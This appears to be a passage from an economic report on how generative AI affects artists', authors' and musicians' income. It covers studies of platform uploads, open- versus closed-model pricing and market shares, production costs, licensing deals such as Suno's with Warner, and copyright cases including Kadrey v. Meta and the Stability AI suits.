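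Selection is a real problem when comparing artists who adopted AI with those who didn't. On Pixiv, artists who later adopted AI were already posting more often than others before the launch, and they had joined the site more recently. On DeviantArt, established artists who adopted AI published 55% to 60% more afterwards, but the most ambitious artists may have been the ones who adopted it. Selection can also work the other way. Among established ebook authors, the more successful were less likely to use AI.

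A widely shared claim about stock images has the same flaw. Notebookcheck's *AI-generated images found to make more money on Adobe Stock* reported a comparison based on customers of Stock Performer, which analyses sales for people who sell stock images. About 13% of its customers who uploaded to Adobe Stock were using AI, and the company had only about half a year of reliable data. People who pay to have their sales analysed are probably more businesslike than most sellers, and the early AI users among them may have been better still at spotting what sells.

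The usual way to separate the effects of using AI from differences between the people who use it is to follow the same people over time. Makridis followed a panel of American workers, asking about job satisfaction and burnout. In any one survey, frequent AI users reported more of both. Much of the link disappeared when he compared each worker's answers with their earlier ones, which suggests that it came largely from differences between workers and between their jobs. No equivalent study has yet followed illustrators' incomes before and after they adopted AI.

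### Forecasts of what creators will lose

Without such data, trade bodies have published forecasts. The best known, from CISAC, puts nearly a quarter of music creators' revenue, or up to €4 billion, at risk by 2028. The forecast, which consultants prepared in 2024, counts as losses both the income that AI music takes from human-made music and the money that AI companies would owe if they paid for the songs they train on. It projects that by 2028 AI music will take about 20% of streaming revenue and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which supply background music for films and advertisements.

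The percentages imply that creators would earn about €16 billion in 2028 without AI and about €12 billion with it. Nobody will be able to observe what creators would have earned without AI, so rising revenue in the meantime does not refute the forecast. Unpaid training fees will not show up as a fall in revenue, because creators do not receive them now.

The forecast of lost sales is easier to check, and losses so far are well below it. Spotify's payouts were still growing in 2025, and genuine plays of AI tracks on Deezer seem to make up less than 0.5% of streams, so their share would have to grow more than fortyfold to reach 20%. Losses as large as the forecast are more likely in background music, because a company making a training video needs a suitable track and rarely a particular composer.

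*The Silent Collapse*, a report by CEPIC, which represents photo agencies, estimates that if AI displaces 5% to 15% of demand for stock images, the annual loss will be $232 million to $698 million. CEPIC multiplied those percentages by the size of the market, an implied $4.6 billion or so. It assumed the percentages and did not measure them.

Goldberg and Lam's results suggest that the range is too low for photographers who avoid AI, whose sales fell by about 30% on the one site studied. It may be too high for agencies, because total sales on the site rose and an agency that accepts AI images also earns commission on them.

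### The top, the middle and the bottom

The theories of creators' pay differ most in their predictions for top earners. The Pixiv study has the most detailed breakdown, but it ranks illustrators by how much they posted before the launch, not by income.

| Illustrators, by number of posts before the launch | Change in uploads relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| Top 1% (at least 12 a month) | About −15% |
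| The rest of the top half | About −7% to −10% |
| Bottom half (about one a month or fewer) | About +7% |

The most prolific illustrators cut back the most. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped occasional posters with sketches and details, but they have no direct evidence. Prolific artists may also depend more on attention, which would have given them more reason to stop when bookmarks fell. Their larger cutback also explains part of the gap between the 10.1% on Pixiv and the 21% on DeviantArt, where Lin studied only artists good enough to have been featured.

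Better artists were not protected elsewhere either. On LOFTER, popular creators reduced their activity more than others. Lin divided DeviantArt's digital artists into three groups by the number of downloads or favourites their earlier work had received, and all three cut their uploads by similar proportions. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* reports that even highly rated human freelancers lost work.

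The stock-image site is the partial exception. The weaker sellers left, and sales of human-made images became more concentrated. The increase in the concentration index that competition authorities use is like a typical market going from seven equal sellers to five. But total sales of human-made images fell by nearly a third, so each of the five would sell slightly less than each of the seven did. The strongest human sellers increased their share of human sales without clearly earning more. None of these results resembles the effect of television, which doubled the number of entertainers in the top 1% of earners.

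On Mihuashi, the growth was in cheap commissions. Prices for personal commissions, such as a portrait of someone's own game character, fell by about 63%, and orders multiplied. Prices for commercial work fell by about 9%, and revenue from it rose by about a third. Zhang and colleagues think companies wanted more intricate pictures than the software could make and may have worried about copyright. Customers with small budgets gained the most, along with artists who could serve many of them quickly.

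Newcomers who use AI are the hardest group to assess. Pixiv had about 23,000 of them among its illustrators by March 2023, but the study's bookmark figures cover only artists who were on the site before the launch. On DeviantArt, new AI artists' work received fewer downloads than that of established artists who had adopted AI. None of the studies records what newcomers earned or what they paid for their software.

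## What open and closed models charge and earn

The best data on AI prices are for text models. Companies charge for these models by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Many software developers buy tokens through OpenRouter, a marketplace where one account gives access to hundreds of open and closed models. Its website shows how many tokens each model processes, which lets economists compare what the two kinds charge and earn.

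### Six times the price

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, combined OpenRouter's prices and usage with models' scores on standard tests. Closed models processed 80% of the tokens in an average month, at about six times the price of open ones. This implies that closed models took about 96% of the money, since 80 tokens at $6 each cost $480 and 20 tokens at $1 each cost $20.

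Quality accounted for little of the gap. Closed models scored about 10% higher, and open models usually caught up within three to six months. Open models were cheap because several companies often sold the same one, since any company with suitable computers could download the weights and sell access.

Nagle and Yue then looked for cases in which buyers chose a closed model although an open one cost less and scored higher. If a publisher pays $6 for work by a closed model that scores 50, when an open model that scores 52 would do it for $1, they count a lost saving of $5. Moving all such purchases to open models would have saved buyers $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57% to 80% of their total spending there. Applying those percentages to three estimates of the whole market gives savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure of $24.8 billion uses the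 smallest market estimate, $35.1 billion, and a saving of about 70%.

The 70% saving is suspiciously high. At average prices, moving every closed-model customer to an open model would cut the total bill by 80%, so the method treats most purchases of closed models as mistakes. Either buyers wasted a lot of money or the test scores don't measure something they care about. Nagle and Yue suggest several explanations, including the cost of changing supplier, trust in a brand, reluctance to use foreign models and poor information, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Much of the $24.8 billion would also come out of model owners' revenue, so it would be a transfer to buyers rather than new wealth.

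### Habit or quality

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found the same puzzle in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. In any month, more than half of the firms used only one model. Most of the others sent over 90% of their work to a single model, which suggests they were trying out alternatives without relying on them.

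Small price cuts did not attract many buyers either. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sold the same model and estimated that a seller who cut its price by 10% sold only slightly over 10% more, so its revenue barely changed. The estimate covers day-to-day reactions, and a firm that has months to rebuild its product around a cheaper model may react more strongly.

Habit is probably not the whole explanation, though. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter, where changing models takes one line of code. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), three in four of the larger teams moved at least a tenth of their usage between models in July 2026, but closed models still received about 91% of the spending.

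Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 came back on 1 July after a three-week suspension over export controls, and its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level. But nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had not used it before. The recovery seems to reflect a steady supply of difficult work that developers did not trust cheaper models to do, rather than customer loyalty.

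Mozilla puts the overall gap between open and closed models at 3%, but the gap is larger on multi-step computer tasks. On a demanding test of these tasks, the closed GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*.

Novelists may not need the most capable models, so they probably have more freedom than programmers to choose a cheap open one. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the best available, while weaker models dominated translation and role-play, in which the software acts out a character in a story. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic collected more than 80% of spending on coding agents, programs that carry out software tasks with little supervision. Much of the spending on the best text models therefore comes from the software industry.

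### Most of the tokens, a quarter of the money

Since those two papers appeared, open models have overtaken closed ones in volume. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open models processed 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending. These shares imply that a closed-model token now costs, on average, roughly ten times as much as an open one.

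Other figures look inconsistent, mostly because they cover different months or marketplaces. Mozilla gives open models roughly a third of usage and 4% of revenue. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, which draws on Mozilla's report, gives 20% and 4%, which matches Nagle and Yue's results. For Mozilla's figures to be right, closed tokens would have to cost 12 times as much as open ones, twice the ratio Nagle and Yue measured, so Mozilla may have combined a recent usage figure with an older revenue figure.

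Mozilla's data are also older than its report. Carey says they come from a set of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, the same number as in the study that a16z's *State of AI* describes. OpenRouter now processes 250 trillion tokens a week.

In June 2026 the investor Tunguz put open models' share on OpenRouter at 69.1%, counting only models that could be identified as open or closed. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported a much lower share on its own gateway for the same month. Vercel counts only four Chinese developers that sell access to their own open models, which leaves out Meta and Alibaba. Its gateway also serves mainly finished applications, whose developers may be slower to change models.

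The gap between the two marketplaces then narrowed. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open models reached 56% of Vercel's tokens in August. Their single-day record was 62%, on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

| Marketplace and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Source |
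|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, 2025 study | 20% | About 4% | Nagle and Yue |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 | 69% | Not given | Tunguz |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | Slightly over a quarter | OpenRouter |

Token counts exaggerate how many people have switched. AI agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but only 21% of requests. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, so its user may pay for the same text dozens of times. A few popular models can also move the totals. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* shows that one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, 28% fewer than the week before but still more than the other nine models in the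 top ten together.

Closed models' revenue has grown despite their smaller share. Paid spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November. Even if closed models had received all of that spending in January, their revenue would have grown about sixfold by November. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that spending has recently levelled off, hardly changing from one four-week period to the next while paid token use rose by 39%.

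### What the marketplaces leave out

OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market when Nagle and Yue studied it. Its customers are unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare models. A company that wants only OpenAI's models can buy from OpenAI directly, and that spending doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. The data therefore probably overstate the share of open models, though they also leave out people who run open models on their own computers.

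Creators are especially likely to be missing from the data. EconoTimes notes that OpenRouter's figures for paid use exclude subscriptions, and many writers use AI by subscribing to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Nagle and Yue also leave out image and video models, as well as models retrained for a special purpose, such as writing in a particular style.

Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, attributes the gap to a lack of tools and support for running open models. This may be a larger problem for painters or songwriters with no technical help than for developers.

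### The cost of generating a novel

The price of generating a book's text with a model is tiny beside the book's other costs. In November 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 for every million tokens that GPT-5 read and $10 for every million it wrote. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, which would cost $1.33 to write.

To keep the story consistent, the model would also need to reread what it had written. If it did so before each of 40 chapters, it would read about 2.7 million tokens, adding $3.33 to the cost of each draft. Ten complete drafts would cost about $47, or $8 with an open model at a sixth of the price. The author could earn the $39 difference by selling about eleven more copies at $4.99.

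The small saving from using an open model helps explain how closed models can keep their higher prices. The best open alternative limits what a closed model's owner can charge, but an author who spends weeks revising the text needs only a slightly better draft to justify paying another $39. The sixfold price gap is a poor guide to how much power the model's owner has over her income.

If competition has pushed the open price down to running costs, at most $39 of the $47 is rent, because the closed model's owner must also recover training costs and may need more computing power.

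### Covers, albums and films

Closed models dominate paid image generation even more than they dominate spending on text. On Vercel's gateway in July, Google's Nano Banana made 45% of the images and OpenAI's GPT Image made 42%. Both are closed, so open models made at most 13% of the images, compared with their 36% share of text tokens that month. The overall share of open image models must be higher, because people who run them on their own graphics cards do not need a gateway.

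Video buyers also mostly chose closed models. ByteDance's Seedance led in both videos made and money spent. xAI's Grok Imagine made 31% of the videos but received 16.4% of the spending, so its videos cost, on average, less than half as much as the others. Video length may explain some of that difference.

The sums involved are small for most kinds of work. The table compares some typical budgets with the cost of using a closed model.

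| Work | Budget | Use of AI | Cost of the closed tool | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book cover | $500 | 100 images at 3 cents | $3 | 0.6% |
| Novel | $10,000 | Ten full drafts | $47 | 0.5% |
| Ten-song album | $40,000 | A year's subscription at $30 a month | $360 | 0.9% |
| Ten-minute film | $20,000 | 6,000 seconds of video at 10 cents | $600 | 3% |

The image price is what Black Forest Labs charges for the higher-quality setting of its newest closed model. The album budget is the low end of the range producers gave Pager and Priest for the cost of a professional recording. The other budgets and the subscription and video prices are round numbers chosen for illustration. The film-maker generates ten seconds of video for every second she keeps.

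Film is the most sensitive to the price of the tool. At 50 cents a second, the footage would cost $3,000, or 15% of the budget. An open model would replace that fee with the cost of computing. If it needed 100 seconds on a processor rented at $2 an hour to make each second of video, the same footage would take about 167 hours and cost about $333. The film-maker would save about $2,667 compared with a service that charged 50 cents a second, but only about $267 compared with one that charged 10 cents.

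The model owner's share of spending also rises when AI replaces people paid from the budget. If an author who had budgeted $500 for a cover makes it herself with AI for $3, the model owner receives everything she spends on it, but less than 1% of the original $500. She saves $497 and the designer loses a commission. Readers may eventually receive part of the saving through lower book prices.

An open image model can cost more than a closed one. A design studio that made 1,000 images a month under Black Forest Labs' $999 monthly licence for downloadable models would pay about $1 per image, compared with 3 cents from the closed service. The licence would be cheaper only above about 33,000 images a month, before counting the cost of the studio's own computers.

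A $2,000 graphics card that runs a freely licensed model pays for itself after about 67,000 images that would otherwise cost 3 cents each. An illustrator who already owns one for games or video editing doesn't need to buy it. If the card draws 600 watts and takes four seconds per image, 100 images use about one cent's worth of electricity. For her, the open model's main advantage is that she can adapt it to her style and make as many images as she likes.

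### Who earns from open models

Companies that host open models receive most of what people pay to use those models. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 such companies on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. Some models had more than 20 sellers. With so many companies selling an identical product, few can charge much above their costs unless they are faster or more reliable than the rest.

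Developers of open models can also earn money by hosting them. In July, open models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled, and over 90% of the increase went to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Their newest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's, but customers paid because the models could do difficult work that had previously gone to closed models. Because the weights are public, the two companies may find it harder to keep earning this money once other hosts offer the same models for less.

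OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, charges 5.5% when customers buy credit, whether they use it on open or closed models. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that OpenRouter had annualized revenue of $140 million in July 2026. At 5.5%, that would mean customers were buying about $2.5 billion of credit a year. But Asplund also reports that OpenRouter's income per token had fallen by about 60% since March as its customers moved to cheaper models.

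Chip makers sell to the owners of closed models and to the companies that host open ones. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate that companies would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, about 15 times their lowest estimate of what customers paid that year for access to text models. The comparison is rough because the infrastructure also runs chatbots and image generators and will last several years, but it suggests that equipment suppliers were receiving far more money than model owners were from selling access to text models.

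### Have open models made closed ones cheaper?

Models of a given ability have become much cheaper to use. According to Carey, text of roughly the quality of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs $0.40. Mozilla attributes most of this drop to the release of open models. Demirer and colleagues estimate a larger fall, about 1,000-fold, for models as good as the best of 2023.

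Neither figure shows that open models caused the fall. Closed firms also competed with each other during those years, and better chips and software made models cheaper to run. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in the explanation it favours. A convincing test would compare the prices of closed models that faced a new open competitor with those of similar closed models that did not.

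The average price buyers pay per token can fall without any closed firm cutting its prices. Vercel's customers paid 13.6% less per token in July than in June, and Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a further fall of 23.2% in August. Vercel calculated that the average price in July would have stayed almost the same if customers had kept using the same mix of models. They saved money by moving to cheaper models, some of them closed. The average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level because most of the company's growth came from GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family.

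At the top of the market, an Anthropic token cost 3.4 times as much as the average token from other companies in June and 4.4 times as much in July. Part of the increase came from the return of Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 model. Anthropic had no very cheap model, so its customers could save a lot only by switching to another company, but it still took 65% of the spending.

The gap between the list prices of closed and open models does not appear to be narrowing. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that the typical closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the typical open one. That ratio had not measurably changed since 2023, and launch prices had not fallen for either kind of model. The analysis weights every model equally regardless of usage and does not adjust for quality.

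The figures suggest that open models limit what closed firms can charge for ordinary work more than for the hardest work. OpenAI has to sell a cheap model if it wants customers who could use DeepSeek instead, while Anthropic can still charge a high price for work that DeepSeek does badly. Writing fiction and making illustrations seem closer to ordinary work, so creators probably benefit from the competition even if they never use an open model.

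### A fee or a share of sales

Model owners that charge for the use of a tool still take a small share of creators' income. Kindle Unlimited paid self-published authors $67.0 million in June 2026. Text-model subscriptions at $20 a month would equal 1% of that sum only if 33,500 authors each bought one. That calculation counts the full price as a cost of writing books, although many people use the same subscription for email, schoolwork or another job. Authors also have other income, so the subscriptions would be a smaller percentage of their total earnings.

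Music gives a similar result. Spotify paid rights holders more than $11 billion in 2025. About 305,000 people paying $30 a month for a song generator would spend 1% of that, or $110 million, in a year. Many customers of such services make songs for fun and never sell them. Their subscriptions are income for the model owner but do not come out of any musician's earnings, so a song service can become a large business without taking much from professionals.

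A company that owns both the model and the store can charge for the model by paying creators a lower royalty. Amazon's lower royalty for Virtual Voice narration costs the author $10,000 on an audiobook that brings in $100,000, far more than any of the tool costs in the table. If Amazon sold the same narration software by the minute, competition from open voice models would limit the price.

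## Licensing deals and lawsuits

AI companies trained their models on songs, books and pictures, mostly without asking the owners. Rights holders sued, and some then sold licences to the firms they had sued. A licence gives them part of a model owner's income even if nobody buys the original works. The dispute between the song generator Suno and the record labels has gone through all these stages, and parts of it are still in court.

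### Suno and the record labels

In June 2024 the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Boston for training its models on their recordings. Warner settled in November 2025, and Suno promised to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones. Suno later signed deals with the music company BMG and with Believe, which distributes independent artists' records. It also agreed to put identifying marks in its audio and limited how many songs subscribers could download each month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

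Suno launched version 6 on 9 September 2026 and said it would retire the older models the same day. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 from scratch on its partners' recordings and on data about users' preferences. Suno makes two versions of every song and records which one the user likes better. Brody said v6 used no data from Universal or Sony.

Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. In August they added a claim that Suno had evaded YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno admitted that it had taken training audio from YouTube, but it disputed the labels' right to bring the claim and accused them of extending an unlawful monopoly over music. On 18 September the labels filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings, because the judge wanted these in a separate case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against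 Suno* (2026). The labels also argue that Suno indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*.

Suno's defence is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. On 30 October it asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge has ruled on that defence in the first, which covers about 560 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so the maximum is about $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for 60,202. Investors recently valued Suno at $5.4 billion, according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*. Courts usually award far less than the maximum, but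 the risk gives Suno a strong reason to settle.

Each settlement ends only one rights holder's claims. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, won a case against Suno in Munich in July 2026. Its Danish and Canadian counterparts are also suing. The publisher Round Hill is seeking damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and it does not intend to settle. In November, owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026).

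### What Warner's artists receive

Suno and its partners have not published how they divide the revenue. Boisvert (2026), in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, reports that neither Suno nor Warner disclosed how many songs Warner had supplied or whether its artists could refuse. Suno did not choose the songs, so Warner controlled what went into the training. Warner also controlled how much of the fee to pass on to its artists, unless their contracts provide otherwise.

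Artists will be able to choose whether to take part in a later Suno product, which the company's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, described as "opt-in experiences built around individual artists". Those who join would be paid. Constantin points out that the labels are paid from the launch of v6, while the artists have to wait for a product that does not exist yet. Believe's artists can also choose whether to join. Believe will be able to distribute songs made on Suno, so it may earn fees from music that competes with its own artists' work.

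Suppose Warner received $10 million and passed on a quarter of it, as in the streaming example, so that the artists' share was $2.5 million. If half of that share belonged to artists who had not yet earned back their advances, the label could keep that half to reduce their debts and pay out only $1.25 million. It might also argue that it owes artists nothing, because the fee did not come from any particular recording. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

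### Deals in other fields

Universal settled with Udio, another song generator, in October 2025. Udio stopped letting users download their songs, and the two companies announced plans for a subscription service that would keep the songs inside it. They did not disclose what Udio paid. Warner settled with Udio the following month, but Sony did not. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that in 2026, after a judge refused to let Sony expand its New York suit against Udio, Sony filed a second suit there against an AI music company.

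Companies have disclosed sums more often outside music.

| Agreement | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and book authors and publishers, 2025 | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book | Past downloading of pirated books |
| HarperCollins and a technology company, 2024 | $5,000 a book, half of it for the author | Three years of use in training |
| Shutterstock and several AI developers, 2023 | $104 million in one year | Images and other media for training |
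| Disney and OpenAI, 2025 | $1 billion, to be invested by Disney in OpenAI | Three years' use of Disney characters in the video service Sora |

Anthropic's settlement is the largest, but it did not set a price for training, because Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use and that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. An author who split the $3,000 equally with her publisher would receive $1,500 once, before lawyers' fees. The HarperCollins offer was worth $833 a year to an author. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures for 2025 imply an average loss of roughly 5% of readers. If a novel earns an author $20,000 a year, a 5% fall in sales costs her $1,000 a year.

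Under the announced deal, Disney, the rights holder, would have invested in OpenAI, the model owner. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the deal lapsed. Rights holders who depend on income from a closed service can lose that income when the owner changes its plans.

### What a licence can control

Suno shows why rights holders might prefer closed models. All its songs are generated on its own computers, so a label that wanted one cent for every song could ask for the company's records. MiniMax has no such records for its open-weight model. A rights holder could still charge it a lump sum before release, but a royalty on each song would depend on users reporting what they made. Black Forest Labs gets such reports from business customers, but they are harder to collect from anonymous hobbyists. Suno can also switch off a model for all its users. A court could stop the developer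 of an open model from distributing it, but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

But Suno's control over its service doesn't let artists see how it treats their work. Constantin notes that Suno has not even said which catalogues it used to train v6. Warner may have negotiated a right to inspect Suno's records, but Warner's artists have no obvious way to use that right.

Licensing may also make models more closed. If labels insist on download limits and the power to retire a model, a developer that publishes the weights can't meet those terms. Developers known for open models also sign deals with labels. In October 2025, Universal announced a partnership with Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, to build tools for musicians.

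### Meta's open model in court

Developers of open models can be sued as easily as owners of closed ones. Thirteen authors, most of them well-known novelists, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train Llama, whose weights it published. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that the training was fair use. Giving the model away did little to help Meta's defense, because Chhabria found that it had ultimately developed Llama for commercial reasons.

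The writers suing Meta made two arguments about lost income, and both failed. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but it could produce only short snippets. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Judge Chhabria rejected this as circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that copying, so the court first has to decide whether the copier owed one.

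Chhabria thought a third argument could have won. Under this theory, which he called market dilution, the copying is unlawful because it helps create a model that floods the market with similar works. Neither the model nor its output has to reproduce the authors' sentences. When a reader buys an AI romance instead of a human one, the human author loses a sale, and he wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution". Courts could ignore this harm when one imitator wrote one similar book, but a model can produce millions.

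Chhabria expected the damage to vary with the kind of work. He thought romances, spy novels and lesser-known biographies were vulnerable, but that readers would still want *The Catcher in the Rye*. He also considered memoirs fairly safe because people read them for their authors.

He wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which developers could not train on copyrighted books. Suppose AI-generated books cut a romance novel's sales from 10,000 copies to 8,000, and books from a model trained only on out-of-copyright works would have cut them to 9,500. The copying then caused a loss of 1,500 copies, not 2,000.

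The thirteen authors had barely mentioned this theory and offered no figures. Meta's expert had found no visible effect of Llama 3 on their sales. Chhabria listed what they would have needed to show:

- that Llama could write such books, or soon would
- that those books competed with theirs
- how many sales they lost
- how much smaller the loss would be if Meta could not copy their books

The study of Amazon novels by Chakrabarty and colleagues helps with the second and third points for genre fiction, but the researchers did not know which model had written any of the books. That gap matters more for an open model, because authors suing the owner of a closed service can ask a court to order the owner to hand over records of what users generated, while Meta has no such records for copies of Llama that run on other people's computers. Openness may therefore make dilution harder to prove.

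### Where the dilution theory stands

Other judges do not have to follow Chhabria's remarks about dilution. The law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) classes them as dicta, comments not needed to decide the case. Alsup had rejected the dilution argument two days earlier, comparing training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also leads to competing works. Chhabria replied that a teacher does not give one person the means to produce countless books.

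No appeals court has reviewed Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In June 2026 the authors asked to appeal early against his ruling on the pirated downloads, but not his finding on dilution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). In July he made them wait so that he could send their appeal up with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Their claim that Meta shared the books with other people while downloading them is still undecided, and a hearing is scheduled for February 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*.

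The ruling covers only those thirteen authors, and others have since sued Meta. Chhabria took over three of the later cases in October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). He has also set a trial for 3 May 2027 in a case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). Textbook authors have proposed a class action over Llama, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*. These plaintiffs can present the sales evidence that the first group lacked.

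If the dilution theory prevails, AI companies will usually end up paying rights holders. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology, since they could buy licences. He also thought that training for nonprofit purposes might still be fair use, which could protect some open models but probably not Meta's.

### The Stability AI cases

Illustrators brought the first major case against an open image model, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in January 2023. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of images taken from the web, and the artists allege that it can reproduce their styles. Copyright does not protect style, so their stronger claims concern copying. In August 2024 a California judge let them pursue claims that Stability copied their pictures to train the model and that it encouraged infringement by distributing the model to other companies.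 The second claim would matter most to developers who publish weights, because it could make them responsible for what others do with their models.

Getty Images, a photo agency, did worse in its London case against Stability. It dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain, but still argued that Stability had brought an unlawful copy into the country by offering the weights for download. In November 2025 the High Court decided that the weights were not a copy of Getty's pictures because they did not store the pictures. Getty won a narrow point about its trademarks and later received permission to appeal. A week after the High Court's ruling, a Munich court decided nearly the opposite in GEMA's case against OpenAI, finding that a model that had memorised song lyrics did contain copies of them.

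The difference could decide whether open models can circulate freely. If weights can contain copies, every website that hosts them and every user who downloads them may be infringing copyright. On the London court's reasoning, a developer could train a model abroad and publish its weights in Britain without owing photographers anything under this rule.

### More rights for artists with little bargaining power

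Winning in court does not guarantee that artists get paid. In *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), the law professor Rebecca Giblin and the novelist Cory Doctorow argue that a few large buyers, such as labels, publishers and platforms, dominate the markets where creators sell their work. If legislators give a singer a new right over AI training, her label can require her to sign it over as a condition of her contract. Giblin and Doctorow compare this to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will also take. They favour measures that give artists more power, such as collective bargaining, open royalty accounts and limits on how long a contract can bind an artist.

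The musicians' lawsuit and the secrecy of the Warner deal fit their argument. The HarperCollins offer fits it less well, because authors could refuse and those who accepted received half the money. Authors usually keep more of their rights than recording artists do, so a publisher that wants to license their books for training may need their permission.

Collecting societies argue that artists can bargain together. A society such as GEMA licenses the works of thousands of songwriters and pays them their share directly, under rules that no single publisher can change. GEMA has proposed that AI music services pay 30% of their net revenue. If the full price of Suno's $24 monthly plan counted as net revenue, songwriters and publishers would share $7.20 per subscriber each month. Stim, GEMA's Swedish counterpart, began offering AI companies a collective licence in 2025.

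A society still has to decide which members the money belongs to. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, notes that measuring how much each work influenced an AI model's output is expensive, since it often means retraining the model without some of the works. Shutterstock's contributor fund pays people in proportion to how much they supplied, so a photographer with 10,000 ordinary pictures would receive ten times as much as one with 1,000 excellent ones. This can also encourage people to upload AI images to claim a larger share.

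Under opt-in schemes, an artist's right to refuse gives her bargaining power only if the model owner needs her work. Liang and Lu propose that an AI output should infringe a work if the model could not have produced it without that work. Their theory also helps explain how much bargaining power an artist has. Suppose paintings lie on a scale from 0 for abstract to 10 for photographically exact, and a model can blend any works it was trained on. From paintings at 2, 5 and 9, it can produce anything between 2 and 9. Without the one at 9, it can't go beyond 5, so that painter could ask for a high fee. If the model was also trained on paintings at 3 and 8, it would lose only the range from 8 to 9, so the painter could ask for less.

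Liang and Lu show that if very unusual works are rare enough, a model trained on a growing collection can eventually produce almost all of its outputs even if any one work is removed. The model owner then loses almost nothing when a typical songwriter opts out, but a great deal when a label withdraws its whole catalogue. If very unusual works keep appearing, a few original artists can still bargain alone.

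### How paying creators can cost them customers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells people's works alongside images from its own AI, trained on those works. In the model, requiring the platform to pay for training raises creators' incomes but also leads more buyers to choose AI images.

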